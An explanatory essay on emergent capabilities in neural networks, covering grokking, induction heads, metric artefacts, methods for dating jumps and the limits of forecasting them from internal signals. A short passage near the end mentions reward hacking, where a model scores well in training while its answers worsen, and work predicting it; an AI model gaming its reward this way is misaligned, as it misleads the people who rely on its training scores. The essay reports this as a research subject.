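# Emergent capabilities in neural networks: detecting them after the fact and forecasting them from internal signals

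## What a sudden capability gain is and when it can be noticed

An emergent capability is an ability that a neural network gains abruptly as it trains for longer or as its builders make it larger. The jump is the range of training time or model size over which the ability goes from nearly absent to present. In the standard example, three-digit addition, small language models got almost every sum wrong, somewhat larger ones did little better, and performance rose steeply past a certain size.

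"Emergence" also has an older, wider meaning. Researchers who study ant colonies, markets and other complex systems use the word when the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because engineers design only the network's structure and its learning procedure. People who have to judge whether a system is safe worry about emergence in the narrower sense of a sudden gain. If a model suddenly became able to find and exploit software flaws, its developers would have less time to prepare than if the ability had grown gradually and visibly.

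### Training, and what one can measure during it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step, a program runs the network on some examples, computes an error called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers later measure things they did not think to measure during training. The seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce related but not identical networks.

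Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every possible next token. The log-probability of the correct answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The loss is usually the average of these values with the sign reversed, measured in nats. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 early in training and 0.1 later, while one wrong answer stays at 0.3 throughout. The log-probability rises from −6.9 to −2.3, but accuracy on that question stays at zero because the wrong answer is still more likely.

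A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. Any score on these held-out examples is a validation metric.

All of these scores come from the network's output. An internal signal is a quantity that a researcher calculates from the network's intermediate steps. Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hidden state as a running sum of the token's encoding and everything the layers so far have added. Attention heads are among the components that add to it. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of one across that token and the ones before it, and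 carries over information from the positions with the most weight.

To find out what a hidden state contains, a researcher can fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the hidden state by learned weights to make a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because they measure it without affecting its training. On a standard set of handwritten digits, probes on the raw image misclassified about 8 percent of images, while probes on the layers of an untrained network misclassified about 2 percent. A good probe score early in training may therefore not reflect anything the network has learned. A high score also does not prove that the network uses the information, because later layers may ignore it, as Barez and colleagues stress.

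### Jumps across model sizes

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Most academic papers use this definition, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). Wei, Tay and colleagues measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and also by the number of parameters. For an emergent ability, performance stays near the level of random guessing until size reaches some threshold, then rises well above it.

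Each point on such a plot is a separate model. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The threshold thus depends on the model family and its training data as much as on the ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while older models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not.

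As CSET observes, the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper treats both as essential. Suddenness also depends on the metric. On six of the emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss was improving even among small models whose accuracy was still near chance, and researchers have since disputed how many reported jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy.

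Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose proposal Berti and colleagues adopt as their standard, require more than a steep curve. They use the word "emergence" only when a network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description is enough to predict what it does. That is a reasonable requirement for a theory of emergence, but the behavioural definition is more practical for forecasting because anyone can check whether an ability has appeared without first establishing what changed inside the network.

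### Jumps within one training run

An ability can also appear while a single network of fixed size trains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this with a function A(t), the network's ability on test examples after t training steps. Most of what researchers know about sudden gains during training comes from two cases.

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Modulo 97, for instance, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 times 2 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It was trained on half of the possible equations and validated on the rest. In the division task, training accuracy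 was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

Meanwhile, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so an engineer who watched only that curve would have had good reason to stop the run. Power and colleagues chose the settings of this experiment to show how late generalisation can start, and the delay is shorter under other settings. A long plateau is not evidence that a jump will follow. In the same paper, networks trained on one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, memorised their training equations but never generalised within the step budget, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from.

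The other case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. At the second B, the head attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and raises the probability of C as the next token. If "The cat sat on the mat" has already appeared in the text, repeating this operation lets the model continue a second "The cat" with "sat on the mat". The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the preceding token into each token's hidden state.

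Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely in the output (copying). They test both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that memorised phrases can't help. They found that such heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Some predictions got worse, however. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

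This second case also shows that a jump along one axis may not appear along the other. The gain of about 0.4 nats was much the same in models of many different sizes, except one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. For the other models, a plot of the gain at the end of training against model size is flat, so the jump appears only along training time. Conversely, the plot that places GPT-3's arithmetic jump at 13 billion parameters does not show at which training step the 13-billion-parameter model learned to add.

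Predicting whether a larger model will have an ability is therefore different from predicting when the ability will appear during a training run. Extrapolating from small models may make the first prediction possible without giving any idea of the second. Likewise, a signal that changes at step 8,000 of a run is informative about that run, but by itself it provides no information about a network ten times the size. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which studies timing within runs, describes prediction across model size as orthogonal to its subject. The two are easy to confuse because both larger models and longer runs need more training compute.

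### Looking back, noticing and forecasting

Suppose a team trains one network and records its accuracy on held-out questions, along with 200 internal quantities. The team agrees beforehand to treat reaching 90 percent accuracy as the event, the moment the ability arrives. Accuracy jumps past that mark at step 10,000. One internal quantity, P, changes at step 9,950, and another, Q, changes at step 8,000. The team notices Q only after the run, when it searches the records for anything that changed early.

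Lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm, which gives P a lead of 50 steps. Even if the team had decided in advance to raise an alarm when P moved, the jump would already have been under way when the alarm came. Such an alarm, called a nowcast, can be useful, e.g. as a prompt to save extra checkpoints, but it leaves almost no time to test the model or change course.

Q looks far better, with a lead of 2,000 steps, a fifth of the time to the event. But the team's finding is a retrospective analysis, not a forecast, because the team already knew about the jump when it chose the signal. It also had 200 quantities to choose from. If each independently has a 2 percent chance of bending noticeably between steps 8,000 and 10,000 for reasons unrelated to the jump, about four will do so, and the chance of finding at least one is roughly 98 percent. The team also decided after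 the fact how large a movement counts. A slightly lower threshold might have put Q's alarm at step 3,000, and a slightly higher one at 9,800.

Even if Q is connected to the ability, an observer tracking Q at step 8,000 would have known that it had moved but not whether accuracy would rise 2,000 steps later, 20,000 steps later or never. A single run cannot provide that information, because it contains only one interval between the change in Q and the rise in accuracy, and no example of a network in which Q moved and the ability failed to appear.

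To use Q for forecasting, the team has to state a prediction before the outcome is known. It might write down that accuracy will pass 90 percent between 1,500 and 2,500 steps after Q exceeds a stated value, and then start a new run with a different seed. If Q exceeds that value at step 7,000, the team is predicting that accuracy will pass 90 percent between steps 8,500 and 9,500. The new run can show that this prediction is wrong, which the original run could not do because the team already knew its outcome.

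Both situations occur in published work. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks a ratio computed from the hidden states of an image network, and disturbs the training of a healthy network by switching to very small batches of data. Within 25 batches, the ratio differed clearly from its value in an undisturbed run, while the training losses of the two runs differed by no more than ordinary noise. This is a real early signal, but the paper states that its lead times rest on thresholds picked after the fact and on one seed per condition, and that many seeds would be needed before they could be quoted as detection times.

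Howe gives a measured example of a nowcast. He trained 30 very small transformers that differed only in their seed, and compared two alarm rules for the arrival of induction. One used the training loss, with the most favourable threshold chosen in hindsight, and the other used the previous-token head. For both rules, the rank correlation between alarm times and actual event times was 0.977, where 1 means the runs are in exactly the right order. The median lead was 50 steps for the loss rule and 975 steps for the previous-token head rule. An alarm can therefore correlate highly with the event and still give almost no warning, so anyone judging a claimed forecast also needs to know its lead time.

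A network's internals and its behaviour need not change together, which is the reason to look inside it. In grokking, as Barez and colleagues recount, the mechanism that generalises grows gradually while accuracy on new examples stays flat. The induction results of Olsson and colleagues seem less promising, because the heads formed in the same window as the ability. However, they had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they could hardly have detected it if the heads had formed shortly before the ability. It is not yet settled whether an observer can use measurements inside a network to detect a jump before it appears in the outputs, under a rule fixed in advance.

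## How to find a jump in validation results after it has happened

To show that an internal signal came before a jump, a researcher first has to date the jump. The usual method uses the model's outputs after training ends. The researcher chooses a metric for one ability, computes it at every checkpoint or model size, sets a criterion for when the ability has appeared, and finds where the curve meets it. The researcher then checks that the jump is not a product of noise or of the metric. The choices in this procedure can shift the date by thousands of steps, and some can create a jump or make one disappear.

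### Choosing a metric and a spacing

A large enough gain appears as a bump in the curve of the loss over all text. Most transitions are too small for that, and Barez and colleagues warn that a smooth curve is not evidence that nothing happened. Researchers therefore build metrics for single abilities. Olsson and colleagues, for example, compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Subtracting one from the other removed most of what the two positions have in common, such as the model's general competence on short passages.

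Many benchmarks test several abilities at once. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on subjects from history to law. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a good score requires both subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format. They reset the final layers of a small language model to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mix, most of the resulting models scored near zero, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they failed to give valid answers. With 10 percent, some still scored near zero and others reached 25 percent or more. A jump from 0 to 25 percent on this test means that a model has learned to pick a letter, which it can do without knowing any of the subjects.

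Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can date a jump. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, saved 73 checkpoints in each of their own 4,000-step runs, which covered about 2 billion tokens. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained for up to 3 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion. The 2.5-billion-token window in which induction heads form could fall entirely between two of these later checkpoints.

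Plots across model size usually have far fewer points. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) had only four model configurations. It treated non-linear growth as a proxy for emergence and fitted only a straight line, because a more flexible curve would have overfitted four points. Data this sparse may show that growth is uneven, but it is unlikely to show where the change happened.

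### Dating the jump

Suppose a model's accuracy at ten checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, is 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.80. The jump is easy to see here, but a study with hundreds of curves needs a rule for detecting jumps.

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, came with two scores for the shape of a curve, linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B). For results y₁, y₂, … in order of model size, the formulas are:

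I = sign(arg max y − arg min y) × (max y − min y)

L = I / √mean[(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²]

B = I / √median[(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²]

I is the range of the results, with a minus sign if the best result comes before the worst. The scores differ only in that L uses the mean of the squared steps between neighbouring points and B uses the median. A few very large steps raise the mean a great deal but barely affect the median, so B is high when most of the gain falls into a few steps. The same formulas work for checkpoints. The example curve has an L of about 5.4 and a B of 78, whereas a straight line between the same end points would score 9 on both.

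B does not show when the jump happened. It also does not account for the distance between model sizes, so leaving out intermediate models can make a gradual rise look like a breakthrough. Nor does it account for the height of the curve. If every accuracy in the example were a hundred times smaller, B would still be 78, even though accuracy would never reach 1 percent.

A piecewise linear fit does give a date. It describes the curve as straight segments that meet at knots k₁ and k₂:

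ŷ(t) = a + bt + c₁ · max(0, t − k₁) + c₂ · max(0, t − k₂)

A program searches for the knots and slopes that give the smallest squared error. In the example, the first knot, where the flat stretch ends, is at about step 6,000.

Another option is to define the event as the earliest checkpoint i for which yᵢ and the next m − 1 scores are all at least an absolute threshold θ. With θ = 0.7 and m = 2, the event falls at step 9,000, and the observer can confirm it at step 10,000. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold prevents a single lucky checkpoint from counting as the event.

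A common threshold is awkward when some runs level off at 60 percent and others at 95. The alternative is to use a fraction f of each run's own maximum, so that the event is the first checkpoint with yᵢ ≥ f · max y. With f = 0.5, the threshold here is 0.40, and the curve first exceeds it at step 8,000. This rule also needs an absolute floor, because a run that never learns still has a maximum. If its accuracy varies between 1 and 3 percent, the rule will report an event at the first score of 1.5 percent or more. Without a floor, every failed run would count as a success, and no negative runs would be left for measuring false alarms.

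| Detector | Result on the example curve | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughness | 78, no date | Once the rise is in the data |
| First knot of a piecewise fit | Step 6,000 | After several checkpoints of the rise |
| Half of the run's maximum | Step 8,000 | Once the curve has levelled off |
| 0.7 held for two checkpoints | Step 9,000 | Step 10,000 |

Breakthroughness, the first knot and the fraction of the maximum cannot forecast a jump, because they all need scores from during or after it. On the first six checkpoints of the example, B is 3, less than the 5 that a straight line would score. The held threshold can be computed during training, but it only detects an ability that the model already shows. Lowering θ lets it detect a jump as it happens, at best. The threshold is better suited to defining the event that another signal has to predict.

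Whether a signal counts as a precursor can also depend on the choice of detector. An internal quantity that changes at step 7,000 does so 2,000 steps before the held threshold and 1,000 before the half-maximum, but 1,000 after the first knot. A claimed lead time therefore means little without the criterion for the event, and a researcher who picks the criterion after seeing both curves can choose whether the signal appears to come first.

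After locating the jump, the first step is to check whether it could be noise. On a test of 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 25 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a rise of a few points between two checkpoints may be chance. A larger test reduces this error. Repeating the run with different random seeds also helps, because when, or even whether, a jump occurs can depend on the seed.

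### Jumps that come from all-or-nothing metrics

More data will not help if the metric itself produces the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many of the published cases. They start with the loss per token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow, e.g. as (N/c)^α for a model with N parameters, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly. Suppose the answer to a task has ten tokens and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is p¹⁰.

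| Accuracy per token (p) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches (p¹⁰) | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate, while exact matches go from rare to common over the same range. A small test makes the contrast sharper. If the model gets each token right with probability p = 0.5, it gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so a test of 100 questions will most likely show a score of zero. This calculation assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say is false. They keep the assumption because it produces curves that look like the published ones.

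"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether such jumps come from the choice of metric, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, improved smoothly with size on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

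"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses published results for BIG-bench. A researcher's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and over 92 percent of the cases came from exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

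Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire an ability suddenly. They also warn that a search for emergent abilities may turn up some by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper's estimate is nearer a million), and a few of them may well look like jumps by chance.

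The paper claims that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, but it does not rule out real ones. Its argument implies that a steep accuracy curve alone is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. An all-or-nothing metric may still be the right one to use. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and if an attacker's program only runs when every token is right, the risk does go from negligible to serious over a narrow range of p.

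### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Some jumps do not depend on thresholds. The induction jump appeared in the loss, which is continuous. In grokking, the loss on held-out examples drops sharply as accuracy rises. However, both changes happen over training time, and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is mainly about model size.

Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested the checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They plotted the results against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than against size or compute. The three models fell on a single curve for each benchmark, so a small model trained for long and a larger one trained for less did equally well if their losses were equal. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval,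 and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved from there.

They therefore defined an ability as emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance stays at chance while the loss ℓ is above a threshold η, and exceeds chance by f(ℓ) below it, where f grows as ℓ shrinks. Scaling laws explain why performance also appears to jump at a certain model size. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss falls with the number of parameters N as ℓ∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where ℓ∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability appears once N exceeds N₀ · (η − ℓ∞)^(−1/α).

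Du and colleagues addressed the objection about metrics by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability of the correct option. It began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score was less clear-cut, since it improved even while the loss was above the threshold. But they show that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. For example, with four options, a model that always gives option A all the probability scores 1.5 on average (lower is better), and one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models scored that low only after the loss had fallen below the threshold.

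They suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves of Schaeffer and colleagues have the same flaw, and calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks. The calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the score. Du and colleagues similarly criticise studies that track only the probability of the correct answer text. If a model assigns a higher probability to every option as it learns the style of exam questions, the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly even though the model gets no better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones.

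This is good evidence that a late start can be real, though weaker evidence that the improvement is sudden. After the threshold, performance climbs gradually as the loss falls, so the curves change slope there but don't jump. The continuous metrics also cover only the two multiple-choice exams. The mathematics results use exact match, so the ten-token argument could still apply to them. Du and colleagues could not look for the threshold in other groups' models, because the largest Pythia model, from an open series with public checkpoints, never beat chance on MMLU or the mathematics problems, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints for LLaMA. The value 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer, and they read it off completed curves.

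Zhao and colleagues found that training runs split into clear successes and failures even when measured by a continuous loss. Because a steep accuracy curve proves little, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous internal measurements, and it still reports discontinuities. Two surveys, by Berti and colleagues and by Barez and colleagues, conclude that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all.

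### Smooth metrics found in hindsight

Google DeepMind (2025) raises a different objection, that a smooth metric found after the jump may be a product of hindsight. Even though the curve was smooth, nobody would have known to watch it beforehand.

In the results of Du and colleagues, the Brier score on MMLU was already improving before the loss fell to 2.2, while the probability of the correct option was flat. Both are reasonable continuous metrics, and an observer at that point would have had to decide which to trust. As with the 200 internal quantities, it is easy after the jump to search through a dozen metrics, keep one that improves steadily and conclude that the ability was predictable all along.

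Schaeffer and colleagues can partly defend their choice of edit distance, because it follows from their model of errors per token and was not picked from a long list of metrics. But they applied it to GPT-3's arithmetic, where the jump was already well known.

A forecaster who chooses a smooth metric in advance also needs to convert it into the ability that matters. In the ten-token example, 50 percent exact matches require p = 0.933, so an observer could extrapolate p to predict the model size that reaches this value. But this conversion is only valid if errors are independent. If they cluster, so that a model tends to get an answer either wholly right or wholly wrong, a p of 0.7 is compatible with anything from 3 to 70 percent exact matches. The conversion therefore has to come from data on models that have already made the jump or from a theory of how the errors are related.

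### Jumps that averages hide

Besides the false jumps that all-or-nothing metrics can produce, validation results can contain real jumps that averaging hides. Suppose a model suddenly learns a grammatical construction that affects one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 nats to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.004 nats, which is easy to miss in the noise. If the model learns a thousand such things at different times, the average loss declines smoothly even though the model learned each one suddenly.

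In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples by the shape of their individual loss curves and found that these groups showed breakthroughs only very early in training. One reason is that a single example can depend on several skills. If one change to the weights lowers the example's loss while another raises it, the two effects partly cancel.

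Their method, POLCA, therefore splits up the loss of each example as well. Between two neighbouring checkpoints the weights move by some amount Δθ, and one can write this movement as a sum of movements along a small set of perpendicular directions b. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on example x is then

Δloss(x) ≈ Σ_b (gₓ · b)(Δθ · b)

where gₓ is the gradient, which describes how the loss on x responds to small changes in the weights. Each term is the part of the change that belongs to one direction. Adding up the terms for a single direction over the whole run gives a curve for that example and that direction, and POLCA groups examples whose curves are alike.

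In a language model, several of these groups matched recognisable points of grammar. One group contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve dropped abruptly. Along another direction, one group contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, like "a plumber" in "my brother, a plumber, called". A second group contained similar-looking phrases that are not appositives, such as items in a list. As the loss in one of these two groups fell, the loss in the other rose, usually by less. The model was apparently learning to tell the two constructions apart, and temporarily got worse at predicting one of them.

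The ordinary loss of these groups stayed smooth, so someone who watched only the model's answers would have seen no sudden change. POLCA's breakthroughs are changes in an internal signal that may precede jumps in behaviour, but they are not themselves such jumps. Some abrupt curves may also arise by chance because there are many directions and groups to inspect, and a recognisable grammatical theme is only an informal safeguard against that. The method currently can't warn of a drop during training, because it groups examples by the shape of their curves over the whole run, including the part after the drop.

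## Why most studies look back rather than forecast

Like POLCA, most methods for studying sudden gains need the completed training run. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to behavioural ones are retrospective. Researchers typically analyse a trained network to identify the structure behind an ability, then measure that structure in the saved checkpoints.

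Some of the best-known examples come from studies that looked back. In language models that learn by filling in hidden words, attention to grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In other models, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance rose quickly. The local learning coefficient, which measures how flat the loss is around a network's current weights, changes at points that match known stages of development, but researchers matched them after training. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

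They do list some real predictions, but of other things. Researchers have used small models to predict whether a larger one will have an ability, and internal features to predict whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) will leave a model misaligned. Perhaps the closest example is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training while the quality of its answers falls. This is an unwanted behaviour rather than a new ability. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted it from quantities such as the diversity of the model's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their predictor would rank the two correctly about 82 percent of the time.

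The survey does not cite Howe, whose scored forecasts of induction appeared in September 2026. Its reference list includes work from August 2026, so his paper may have come too late. The paper would not have changed the survey's verdict much, because Howe studied one ability in small models and registered his predictions in his own public code repository, not with a third party. In his review of earlier work, he found several proposed warning signals, but no study that reported lead time at a controlled false-alarm rate. He had an interest in finding that gap, but Barez and colleagues describe much the same one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, researchers also cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast.

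### Too little public data

The best-documented reasons that most studies look back rather than forecast concern data. To test a forecasting rule, a researcher needs checkpoints from before the jump across many training runs, including some in which the jump never happens. Public collections of models rarely include all of these.

For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) needed public models with checkpoints from before induction heads form, which earlier studies had placed between 64 million and 3 billion training tokens. They judged Pythia to be the only suitable family. OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first comes after about 4 billion tokens, which they thought was probably too late.

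They seem to have been too pessimistic. Howe later tested OLMo on repeated sequences of random tokens and counted induction as present once the repetition improved the model's predictions by 2 nats. The first generation of OLMo had reached only 0.71 nats after 8 billion tokens, though its previous-token head had already formed, and it passed the threshold by 12 billion. Aoyama and colleagues looked at attention patterns rather than predictions, so some induction heads may have started to form before 4 billion tokens, but the ability had not fully developed by then.

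Even so, the wide spacing between checkpoints makes the lead time very uncertain. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was still absent, and the ability was present by 21 billion. An alarm raised at the earlier checkpoint could have given anywhere from almost no warning to 20 billion tokens of warning. Pythia's checkpoints are closer together, but its copy advantage still rose from 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion tokens to 9.7 at the next checkpoint Howe examined.

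Researchers can get denser checkpoints by training their own models. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over 1 billion tokens, including one every million tokens between 1 and 10 million. This was practical because most of their models had only 50 million parameters. They also knew roughly when induction heads form. With an ability that nobody has seen before, a team would not know when to save checkpoints more often.

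Most public model families also offer only one run for each combination of model size, data and training settings. Howe found that all five Pythia models he tested made the induction jump at about 2.1 billion tokens. Predicting 2.1 billion every time would have been right for all five without any internal measurement, so these models cannot show whether an internal signal improves the forecast. The main result of Aoyama and colleagues is that the timing depends on the batch size and the length of the training passages. The Pythia models share both, so their agreement fits that result.

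Howe's 30 transformers differed only in their seed, and their jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the latest took 1.31 times as long as the earliest. When the timing varies this little, it takes many runs to tell a good forecast from always guessing the same step. Howe could do many runs because his models were small enough for a single consumer graphics card, whereas the developer of a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, usually has one full run to learn from. Some public work does compare seeds, including a study by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), described by Barez and colleagues, which found that abilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

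Forecasters need negative runs to count false alarms, but these runs are even harder to find. According to Howe, no public suite includes runs in which the ability was unable to form. Some negative runs happen by accident, like the networks of Power and colleagues that never learned x³ + xy² + y. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads did not form when the training passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 percent of the passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. The paper shows the flat curves of these models but leaves them out of the plot of emergence points, which is reasonable because a model without induction heads has no emergence point, and other experiments in the paper study what makes the heads form at all.

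The shortage of negative runs is documented, but the reason for it is only inferred. A run that produces no new ability costs as much as one that does, and most researchers would probably find the negative result harder to publish.

### What researchers choose to measure

Even with plenty of checkpoints, a researcher has to know what to measure. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network. In modular addition, for example, researchers could track the growth of the mechanism only after working out that the trained network adds numbers using trigonometric identities. This reason for looking back is well documented and hard to avoid the first time anyone studies an ability. Once the measure exists, however, researchers can apply it to a new run whose outcome they don't know.

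The influence of benchmarks is harder to prove. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023), a theoretical paper on how networks learn, refers in passing to the "preponderance of performance metric data". Most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed by Berti and colleagues use the behavioural definition of emergence, which also favours such data because it requires only the test scores of finished models.

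Benchmark scores are popular partly because researchers can use them to compare models that have little else in common. Wei and colleagues could put GPT-3 and LaMDA on the same plot because both had answered the same questions. Outside researchers did not have the weights of either model, so they could study the answers but not the hidden states. Internal measures are also harder to apply across different architectures. A previous-token score, for instance, has no meaning in a network without attention heads.

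The reliance on benchmarks has therefore plausibly held back forecasting from internal signals, but this is an inference, since none of these papers measures the effect. Professional incentives have plausibly held it back too, though that is also an inference. A researcher who explains a known jump runs little risk of being wrong about whether it happened, while a forecaster may have to publish a failed prediction. Howe's paper includes a table that few authors would want to publish, listing eleven failed rules, predictions and design choices. In four of these cases, a result met a criterion he had set in advance for giving up a claim.

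Researchers also disagree about what a forecast should predict. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a consensus on what evidence is enough to call an ability emergent, and suggests that a discontinuous curve across model sizes may not be enough. Without an agreed standard, two teams can watch the same training run and disagree about whether a forecast came true.

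### A stricter definition of emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) bases its stricter definition of emergence, which requires an internal reorganisation, on physics. Physicists can predict how water flows from a few bulk properties, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. The equivalent in a neural network would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

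Test scores cannot show that such a compression has taken place, because a model may also do well by memorising similar examples or using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its hidden states. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitate to call this emergence, for two reasons. There was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves, and another study described the internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb, which would make it much less compressed than it first seemed.

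Forecasters cannot apply this standard in full until the ability has arrived, because successful performance is part of the required evidence. The definition also does not specify how much compression is enough or how long before the ability it should appear. One of the examples that Krakauer and colleagues find more persuasive is unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. In that work, the statistical structure of the weights changes just as the test loss peaks before its final descent. A signal that changes at the same time as the behaviour could at best help researchers detect the change as it happens.

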